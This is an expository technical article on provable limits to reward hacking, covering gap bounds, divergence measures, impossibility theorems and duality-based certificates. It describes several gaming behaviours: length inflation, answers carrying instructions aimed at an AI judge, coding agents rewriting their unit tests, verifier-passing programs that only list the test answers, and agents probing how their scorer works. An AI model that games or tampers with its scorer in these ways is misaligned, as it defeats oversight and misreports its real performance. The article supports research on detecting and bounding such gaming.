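# Provable limits on reward hacking and on the manipulation of learned reward scores

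## What a guarantee against reward gaming consists of

Reward hacking, or reward gaming, is a failure in which an AI system earns a higher score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. It can arise wherever developers train or select a system using a score that only approximates what they want, such as a learned model's rating of an answer, a judge's grade or the result of a test program. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem and sketched a typical course, in which the score and real performance rise together for a while, then real performance collapses while the score keeps climbing. Most countermeasures are practical methods without guarantees. A smaller body of work proves that the score cannot overstate real performance by more than some amount, or that real performance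 cannot fall below some level.

Stating such a limit takes a few terms. The measured reward, or proxy, is the score on which developers actually optimise the system. The true reward is the quantity they want, which nobody observes during training except perhaps for a few outputs that someone checks with care. A policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each output or action. The reference policy is a trusted starting policy on whose outputs the measured reward is reasonably accurate. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the expected measured reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi)$ for its expected true reward, both on the same scale. The reward gap is then

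$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

A positive gap means that the measured reward is higher than the policy's true reward. Papers differ on the sign convention. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts true from measured reward, as here, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts measured from true.

### A scorer that overrates long answers

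Chat models get much of their style from reinforcement learning on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model until its answers score higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that long answers are overrepresented among the preferred ones in such data. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters mistake length for thoroughness because complex answers are hard to judge. The reward model then learns the correlation between length and preference.

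Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two small chat models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, against an openly available reward model. The average length of answers on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto roughly doubled, from about 1,150 tokens (word pieces) to about 2,350. That benchmark's judge does not correct for length, and the smaller model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 and the larger one's from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, the larger model's score rose only from 50.2 to 53.5, and the smaller one's fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

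The comparison is rough, because neither benchmark is the true reward and they use different questions. The length-corrected one is probably the better stand-in. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with a ranking by human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. If so, both models appeared to improve a lot, but the smaller one got worse and the larger one got only slightly better. Li and colleagues also ran a variant that scales the reward down for long answers. The smaller model then reached 85.9 on the uncorrected benchmark with 1,377 tokens, and 44.1 on the corrected one, so the extra thousand tokens it used without the scaling had not improved its scores.

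An older experiment, in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), measured the share of a gain in reward score that length alone can explain. It compared answers from before and after training only when they were similar in length. Under this comparison, 2% of the gain in measured reward remained on one question-answering dataset, and 27% and 53% remained on two other datasets.

### Three ways to inflate the score

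In the length case, the optimiser searched for high scores and found a region where the scorer errs, without anyone intending to cheat. Training, picking the best-scoring of many sampled answers, and rewriting a prompt are all ways to run such a search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored favourably, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

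An outsider can also craft inputs to exploit a finished scorer. When a language model is the judge, an answer can contain instructions to the judge, or formatting that triggers approval regardless of quality. Wang and colleagues describe both as tricks that a trained policy may discover on its own, but a person submitting an essay for grading can use them too.

The remaining route is to corrupt what developers use to build the scorer, which can be the preference data, the labels or the human judges. Wahi mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt. The policy itself can cause such corruption if it has access. Skalse and colleagues call it reward tampering when an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward. An AI coding agent that rewrites its own unit tests is an example.

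These routes need different proofs because each has a different set of worst cases. The proof must cover possible policies when an optimiser exploits the score, possible inputs when an outsider manipulates it, and possible changes to the datasets or judges when the corruption happens earlier. For example, a proof that covers every policy within some distance of the reference policy gives no guarantee about a scorer retrained on poisoned labels.

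### A ceiling on the gap and a floor under the true reward

Papers on the subject prove two kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. An upper bound on the reward gap limits how much the score can overstate a policy's true reward, while a lower bound on the true reward limits how bad the policy can be. Wahi gives an example small enough to check by hand, with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers.

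| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while scorer B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi pushes the policy towards higher scores in several ways. Below, a "limited push" shifts the probabilities by a bounded amount along one fixed direction, as a stand-in for a change of prompt. A "hard push" can set any probabilities, with only a weak penalty for departing from the reference policy.

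| Policy | Measured reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, scorer A | 0.300 | 0.308 | −0.01 |
| Limited push, scorer A | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.19 |
| Hard push, scorer A | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.53 |
| Reference, scorer B | 0.750 | 0.308 | 0.44 |
| Limited push, scorer B | 0.870 | 0.042 | 0.83 |

After the hard push against scorer A, more than half of the measured reward is illusory, but the policy is still better than the one it started from. Against scorer B, the gap grows by less (0.39, compared with 0.53 for the hard push against A), but the true reward falls almost to zero. The size of the gap therefore does not show whether optimisation did harm. Wahi also gives an even clearer example, in which a scorer adds the same constant to every output's true reward. The gap can be arbitrarily large, but optimisation does no harm because the scorer still ranks the outputs correctly.

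*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) calls the scorer's average error on the chosen answers the "hacking gap" and the loss of true reward "regret". Deciding whether a loss counts as hacking requires a baseline, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the reference policy. It defines an optimised policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's, provided that the measured reward was a sensible proxy, meaning that it correlated positively with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Only the last row of the table has a true reward below that baseline, and it fails the correlation condition. Scorer B gives its highest score to the most common output, which is also the worst, and its correlation with the true reward is negative. By this definition, no row counts as reward hacking, and the collapse under scorer B happens because the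 scorer was bad from the start.

The two promises are connected because $J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - g(\pi)$. The measured reward can be observed, so a proof that the gap is at most $c$ also proves that the true reward is at least $\hat J(\pi) - c$. How useful this bound is depends on $c$. In the example, the largest gap across all possible policies is 0.9 for either scorer. For the limited push against A, this gives a lower bound of 0.792 − 0.9 = −0.108, but the true reward can't be negative. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is correct but no tighter than the range of the reward itself.

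### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Better numbers come from restricting attention to policies near the reference, which requires a measure of nearness. The basic quantity is the density ratio, $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which gives how many times more likely an output $y$ is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Two common measures summarise it. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratio under the new policy, and the chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under the reference policy:

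$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log w(y), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\bigl(w(y)-1\bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose a model can only answer concisely or pad its answer. The reference policy pads 10% of the time and the new policy pads 50% of the time. Padding is then 5 times as likely as before and a concise answer 0.56 times as likely; these are the density ratios. The KL divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms) and the chi-squared divergence is 1.78. If padding instead rises from 0.1% to 10%, its density ratio is 100. KL divergence is then lower, at 0.37, but chi-squared divergence is much higher, at 9.8. Chi-squared divergence gives far more weight than KL to large increases in rare outputs, which are the outputs on which a scorer has been checked least.

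For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, these output probabilities are all there is. An agent that acts over many steps needs the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each pair of state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Bigr].$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and the bold 1 equals one when the pair occurs at step $t$ and zero otherwise. Suppose an agent at work can slip into a loophole it never leaves, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If it slips with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, it spends about 1% of its discounted time in the loophole, but if the probability is 1 in 100, it spends about half. The KL divergence between the two policies' action choices while at work is only 0.04. Laidlaw and colleagues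 show the same effect in a simulator of diabetes care, where slightly smaller insulin doses at each step lead to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore measure divergence between occupancy measures. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, where $R$ is the true reward of each pair. The gap is also linear, so optimisation theory can be applied.

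### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a computed number with a proof that, under stated assumptions, no exploit in a stated set can exceed it. Wahi gives a simple one, which assumes that the scorer's error (measured minus true reward) always lies within an interval of width $M$. Moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ then changes the average error, or gap, by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the limited push against scorer A, $M$ is 1 and the KL divergence is 1.22, so the gap can grow by at most 0.78 and the true reward is at least 0.02. This bound is valid but too weak to help anyone decide whether to deploy, since the reference policy already has a true reward of 0.308.

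Laidlaw and colleagues assume something else, namely that measured and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ on the reference policy's own outputs. Their theorem is a floor:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of true and measured reward under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ compares the occupancy measures. The gain in score counts in the policy's favour, and the distance travelled counts against it, less so when the correlation is strong. For scorer A the correlation is 0.93. The limited push has a chi-squared divergence of 4.97, and the floor comes out at 0.556, close to the actual 0.603 and well clear of the starting point. The hard push has a divergence of 27.8 and a floor of 0.292, just under the starting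 point, so the theorem no longer certifies an improvement that did in fact take place. For scorer B the correlation is −0.43. The assumption fails and there is no certificate, which is as it should be.

The allowed set contains the cases the number covers. In this theorem, it contains every policy within a given chi-squared divergence of the reference and, less obviously, every true reward with the stated correlation and spread. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses such a set of rewards directly by training the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward with correlation $r$. For the other ways to inflate a score, the allowed set would contain inputs or changes to the training data.

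The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about the scorer's error. If we knew only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, we would have to allow $M = 2$ in Wahi's bound, and the floor would drop below zero. The correlation bound is much tighter because it uses more information. It requires knowing the true reward on the reference policy's outputs well enough to state $r$, $\sigma$ and the starting level. The example gives these values, but in practice people would estimate them from a sample of checked outputs. The certificate would then also need a confidence level, for instance that the procedure yields a valid floor in 95% of samples. This percentage accounts only for chance variation between samples. It is not the share of answers that are sound, and it does not cover the chance that the assumption is false.

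A certificate puts an upper bound on the worst gap across all exploits in the allowed set, including those nobody has thought of. Testing gives a lower bound, because testers try only some exploits and the worst gap may be larger than any they find.

Length bias shows how much a test of a reward model can differ from what happens when models are trained against it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths answers, varying the length while holding correctness fixed. All five had a length-related bias, but the familiar preference for long answers appeared in an older model, while several newer ones penalised length. One of the five was the reward model under which Li and colleagues' chat models doubled the length of their answers. The two findings don't contradict each other, because maths solutions differ from chat, but the test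 could not have predicted the doubling. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, records a similar problem. Checking and correcting the scorer for length bias in advance often failed to prevent the bias once training began, so the developers monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the scorer whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

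## Why nothing can be proved without an assumption about the scorer's errors

Both floors for scorer A relied on information about its errors. Several theorems show that without such information, it is impossible in general to design a score that never rises while real performance falls, or to watch training closely enough to notice when this happens.

### Scores that never misrank two policies

Skalse and colleagues call a measured reward hackable if there are two available policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, with

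$$\hat J(\pi_2) > \hat J(\pi_1) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_2) < J(\pi_1).$$

An optimiser that moved from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ would raise the score and do harm. If no such pair exists, the measured reward is unhackable. Two kinds of reward meet this condition for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent reward ranks all policies as the true reward does. The theorem is that no other reward is unhackable if the system can use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that may choose actions at random.

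Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, this score is unhackable, because a plan with a higher score is never worth less than a plan with a lower one. The score becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores less, at 0.9, but is worth more, at 1.9.

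The reason is that expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. In a two-dimensional picture, the possible occupancy measures form a filled shape, and each policy is a point in it. Policies with equal true reward lie on parallel straight lines, and an arrow at right angles to these lines shows the direction in which true reward rises fastest. The measured reward has its own lines and arrow. If the two arrows differ by one degree, then from any point inside the shape there is a one-degree wedge of directions in which the score rises and the true reward falls. The wedge disappears only if the arrows point the same way (the rewards are equivalent) or one reward has no arrow (it is trivial).

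The argument works in any set of policies with some area, however small, so discarding bad policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues apply it to policies whose reward is close to the maximum and to almost deterministic policies. It also applies to the policies within a small distance of a reference policy that gives every action some probability, so staying close to such a policy can't make a score unhackable.

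Finite sets of policies are different because the reward's arrow can tilt without changing the order of a few scattered points. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two distinct occupancy measures, some non-trivial reward is unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on one straight line. If the true reward's arrow turns slowly towards the opposite direction, any two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward at the first tie is the one described in the theorem. If all the points lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and that reward is trivial. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can agree with the first, reverse it or rank them equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial.

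The finite version could apply to a developer choosing among a dozen saved copies of a model. However, it only guarantees that a suitable score exists, and finding that score would require knowing the true reward.

### Small errors and long horizons

The theorem on stochastic policies concerns whether a harmful move exists, not how much harm it does. If the arrows for the score and the true reward are one degree apart, a step that doesn't lower the score can reduce true reward by at most 1.7% as much as an equally long step in the worst direction. A scorer whose error never exceeds 0.01 on any output is probably still hackable, but raising its score can never lower true reward by more than 0.02. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It also counts policies with low scores and high true reward that an optimiser would be unlikely to find, and their example is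 a dish-washing robot that also solves climate change.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that train inside a world model, a learned simulator of how the environment responds to actions. Even if the reward is correct, an error in the simulator can misrank two policies, putting them in the opposite order from reality. The straight-line picture no longer works because the same policy has different occupancy measures in the simulator and in reality. The proof instead compares how the policy's value in each changes as its action probabilities change. If at some point a small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, there is a misranked pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two rankings are the same. As with rewards, on any set of policies with some area, every imperfect world model misranks a pair unless it is trivial or equivalent.

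The paper finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies and presents this as bad news, but its counterexample is milder than that suggests. The example has three policies. However the environment behaves, one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one earns something in between. Every world model therefore ranks them correctly, which makes all world models equivalent on this set and leaves no non-equivalent pair that could be unexploitable.

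The same paper also shows what an assumption about the size of the error can achieve. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective number of steps the agent plans ahead, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). For every policy, the value in the simulator then differs from the real value by at most

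$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

The simulator and reality therefore cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both margins larger than $B$. Those margins would add up to more than $2B$, but each policy's value error can contribute at most $B$ to their sum. With a 1% error per step and a horizon of 10 steps, $B$ is 0.83, or about 8% of the largest possible total reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50%. The bound is tight, so even a simulator that is 99% accurate at each step gives a weak guarantee for long tasks.

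### Different truths behind the same observations

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that observed rewards alone are not enough for a developer to notice a scorer's errors as they occur. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy that could be chosen knowing the true rewards. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

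They illustrate this with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. In a simplified version, the robot can either stand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0. The sensor may be right, or the true rewards may be the other way round. The robot gets the same readings in either case, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower, it loses $1-p$ of the achievable reward if the sensor is right and $p$ if it is wrong. The larger of these losses is at least one half, so every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the maximum possible loss of 1. The general proof replaces every true reward $x$ with $1-x$ and adjusts the corruption so that the observations stay the same.

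Everitt and colleagues point out that this result is not very surprising, because a corruption function that can do anything breaks every link between observed and true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reach a similar conclusion even though they allow a much narrower range of errors. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and returns 1 or 0. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and can err only by accepting a wrong one. They also assume that the monitor sees everything training produces, including prompts, responses, verdicts, and the policy's parameters and gradients.

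Two training runs can have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices, even if every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier is a fixed program, so it returns the same verdict, and the training algorithm makes the same update. The policies are therefore still identical at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs produce identical records. A deterministic monitor that uses only the record must give the same answer for both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first run or misses the errors in the second. A randomized monitor does no better, because its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

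Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help. For any accepted response, there is an assignment under which the monitor labels it wrongly at least half the time. No method that uses only the record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. If the correct and incorrect responses were swapped, the record would be the same and the method would suppress the correct ones. This limit also applies to penalties for moving away from a starting policy when nothing else is known about that policy.

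Suppose a verifier accepts two programs, one that solves the problem and one that only lists the answers to the test cases. Anyone who reads the code can tell them apart by knowing what the task requires, but the verdicts don't contain this knowledge. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can rule out assignments, and that their result then doesn't apply. They prove that no monitor of the record works for every assignment, but a well-informed monitor could still work on many tasks.

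The score curve can be equally uninformative in practice. In a simple simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of wrong responses among those the verifier accepted at the start. The acceptance rate rose in every case. Correctness rose when the initial share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace a sequence of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

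### The argument that gaming is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim: that any optimised AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An output has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the designers give quality $i$ a weight $w_i$. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with weights $r_i$. The agent divides a limited budget of effort as if the weights were

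$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if scored},\qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if unscored},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the score rather than the designers' aim drives its behaviour. Since unscored qualities lose the most weight, the agent gives them too little effort and the true value falls below the best achievable.

For example, take two qualities with all weights equal to 1, $\lambda = 0.5$, and quality that grows with the square root of effort. An even split of effort maximizes true value, but the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality. This distortion is inevitable in the model, but here it lowers true value by only 5%.

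The main weakness is in how the model derives these weights. Wang and Huang present as undeniable the axiom that an evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities. But the designers' own weighted sum of all the qualities is a single number, so it satisfies the axiom, and an agent that maximises it does exactly what the designers want. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. If that is the direction in which true value rises, though, the others don't matter. Even the proof that gaming must happen therefore needs an assumption about the scorer's errors, namely that the scorer gives no weight to something the designers care about.

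The model also assumes that effort on one quality does not affect another. Wang and Huang concede that correlations between qualities weaken the distortion, for instance when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They expect some distortion to remain as long as the correlations are imperfect.

Their second result concerns agents with many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming grows without bound, but this doesn't follow from their own model. Keep the numbers from the two-quality example, let every pair of tools add one quality, and score five qualities per tool:

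| Tools | Qualities | Scored | Loss of achievable true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The percentage loss rises and then falls, and the absolute loss levels off. When almost nothing is scored, nearly all qualities keep the right weights relative to one another, so the agent divides most of its effort sensibly. A real agent that optimizes only its score would behave much worse, but the model excludes that case by requiring $\lambda < 1$.

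### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

The impossibility proofs about hidden truth replace one possible truth with another without changing anything observable. An assumption makes a guarantee possible if it rules out the replacement.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the measured reward correlates positively with the true reward $x$ under a trusted reference policy. This rules out the replacement of $x$ with $1-x$ that Everitt and colleagues use, because the replacement reverses the sign of the correlation. The assumption gives no protection on outputs that the reference policy never produces. The picture with the arrows still holds, so the score remains hackable, but the possible harm now has a limit that depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

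If we assume that an attacker makes only small changes to an input, such as replacing a few words with synonyms, we can bound how much the score changes by analysing the scorer alone. To bound the reward gap, we must also assume that the score was accurate for the original input and that the changes did not affect its true quality.

For corrupted data or judges, the usual assumption limits how much is corrupt. If five judges grade an answer and at most two are corrupt, the median grade lies within the range of the three honest grades. Three corrupt judges could set the median to any grade. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption about states: some are known to be safe, and at most a given number of the others are corrupt. All their examples violate the alternative assumption that the error is small everywhere. In one, a boat-racing agent circles a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly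 and loses every race, so its observed reward is high but its true reward is close to zero. Limiting the number of corrupt states is more realistic, but they prove that even with this limit and other assumptions that make the task easier, an agent that tries to infer and correct the corruption can do almost as badly as possible.

If someone checks a response and finds it wrong, that true label directly rules out every assignment that counts the response as correct. In the digit-replacement experiment, Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct the training updates. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Their formal guarantee assumes that the checks cover all the accepted errors, so the 95.2% result is experimental and not proved.

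*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that if a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, making that objective safe would take an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The information a measured reward carries about the true one, counted in bits, can't exceed what the designers supply in preference data or instructions. Under the paper's conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is a reason to combine labels with a limit on optimisation, as many certificates do.

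All these assumptions presuppose that the agent can't alter the scorer. Moya and colleagues keep the verifier fixed, and a bound computed from a reward model's weights holds only for those weights. Everitt and colleagues treat an agent that hijacks its reward channel as having reached a corrupt state, so their limit on corrupt states would have to include every state the agent could reach by tampering. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some level of capability an agent gains more by degrading its evaluation, for instance by producing outputs that are harder to assess, than by doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to learn how their scorer worked.

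## How an upper limit is proved: the dual problem

Suppose a scorer overrates 1% of a reference policy's outputs by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is 0.1, but training against it will make the overrated outputs more common. We can prove an upper limit on the reward gap for every policy near the reference by using a related minimisation problem, called the dual problem, in which every candidate solution, optimal or not, gives a valid upper limit.

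### The worst gap as a maximisation problem

Let $e(y)=\hat R(y)-R(y)$ be the scorer's error on output $y$, the measured reward minus the true one. A policy's gap is the average error on its own outputs. Because $\pi(y)=w(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the gap is also a weighted average over the reference policy's outputs, with the density ratios as weights:

$$g(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e].$$

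The weights can't be negative, and they average 1 under the reference policy because the new probabilities must sum to 1. If $D(w)$ measures the distance from the reference policy and $K$ is the limit on it, the worst gap is

$$G=\max_{w}\bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]\;:\;w\ge 0,\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]=1,\;\;D(w)\le K\,\bigr\}.$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies the same change of weights to agents that act over many steps, replacing output probabilities with occupancy measures.

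Operations researchers have studied problems of this form since 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field, in which researchers look for decisions that do well even under the worst probability distribution in an allowed set. The survey calls the search for that distribution "nature's subproblem". In reward gaming, training performs this search, and the worst distribution is the policy that exploits the scorer most.

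The choice of distance determines whether outputs that the reference policy never produces can affect the worst case. A policy that produces such an output has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, so any finite limit on either divergence excludes it. But total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so a limit of 0.09 lets a policy move 9% of its probability to such an output. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case then depends on the largest error on any output.

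### Bounds from below and from above

Any policy in the allowed set gives a lower bound on $G$. If testers find one that makes the flaw five times as likely, its gap is 0.5, so the worst gap is at least 0.5.

For an upper bound, replace the limit with a price. Choose a number $\lambda\ge 0$ and add $\lambda(K-D(w))$ to each policy's gap. A policy within the limit has $D(w)\le K$, so the added term is not negative:

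$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]+\lambda\bigl(K-D(w)\bigr).$$

Now drop the limit and maximise the right-hand side over all policies. A larger set can only have a larger maximum, so

$$G\;\le\;\lambda K+\max_{w}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]-\lambda D(w)\bigr\}.$$

This inequality, called weak duality, holds for every $\lambda\ge 0$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. A poor choice of $\lambda$ gives an upper limit that is higher than necessary but still valid. Someone checking a certificate can therefore evaluate the formula without trusting the search that produced $\lambda$.

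The worst possible gap lies between the largest gap testers have found and the lowest upper limit the dual has given. If these are 0.5 and 1.6, more testing may raise the 0.5, and a better $\lambda$ may lower the 1.6. If the two numbers meet, the exploit found is the worst possible and the upper limit cannot be lowered. Kuhn and colleagues prove many exact results this way. They also prove strong duality, meaning that the best dual value equals the true maximum, for KL and chi-squared limits above zero, provided the average error under the reference policy is not minus infinity.

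### Ceilings for three kinds of limit

For a KL limit, the maximisation inside the dual has an explicit solution. As *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) shows, the worst policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(e/\lambda)$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Call this policy $\pi^*$. Writing out the logarithms gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[e^{\,e/\lambda}\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

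where the first $e$ in the exponential is the usual constant and the second is the error. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same, so the left-hand side is largest at $\pi=\pi^*$. The worst gap within a KL divergence of $K$ is therefore

$$G_{\mathrm{KL}}(K)=\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda K+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[\exp(e/\lambda)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

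A chi-squared limit leads to a simpler formula. Let $\bar e$ be the average error under the reference policy. Since $w-1$ averages zero, we can subtract $\bar e$ from the error without changing the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]-\bar e=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\bigr]\le\sqrt{\chi^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. If the chi-squared divergence is at most $\rho$, the gap is at most $\bar e+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}$. The policy that reaches this limit has weights $w=1+\sqrt{\rho/\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,(e-\bar e)$. If any of these weights is negative, the limit still holds, but no policy reaches it. The general dual that Kuhn and colleagues derive stays exact in that case because it sets negative weights to zero.

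The lower bound on true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for correlated rewards follows from the same inequality, applied to a different error. If we divide each reward by its standard deviation under the reference policy and define the error as the measured reward minus $r$ times the true reward, where $r$ is their correlation, then the variance of the error is $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$. By the inequality, the policy's gain in measured reward, minus $r$ times its gain in true reward, is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Solving for the gain in true reward gives their theorem.

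The remaining limit caps the density ratio itself, so that no output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The worst policy raises the outputs with the largest errors to the cap. Once it has done so for a share $q$ of the reference policy's outputs, it has used up all its probability. Its gap is therefore the average error over the worst $q$ share of outputs, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. The dual is

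$$\min_{\tau}\;\Bigl\{\tau+\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[\max(e-\tau,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Any threshold $\tau$ gives an upper limit on the gap. The gap equals $\tau$ plus the weighted average of $e-\tau$. Replacing negative values of $e-\tau$ with zero cannot lower this average, and neither can then raising the weights on the other outputs to their largest allowed value, $1/q$.

### One flaw under all three limits

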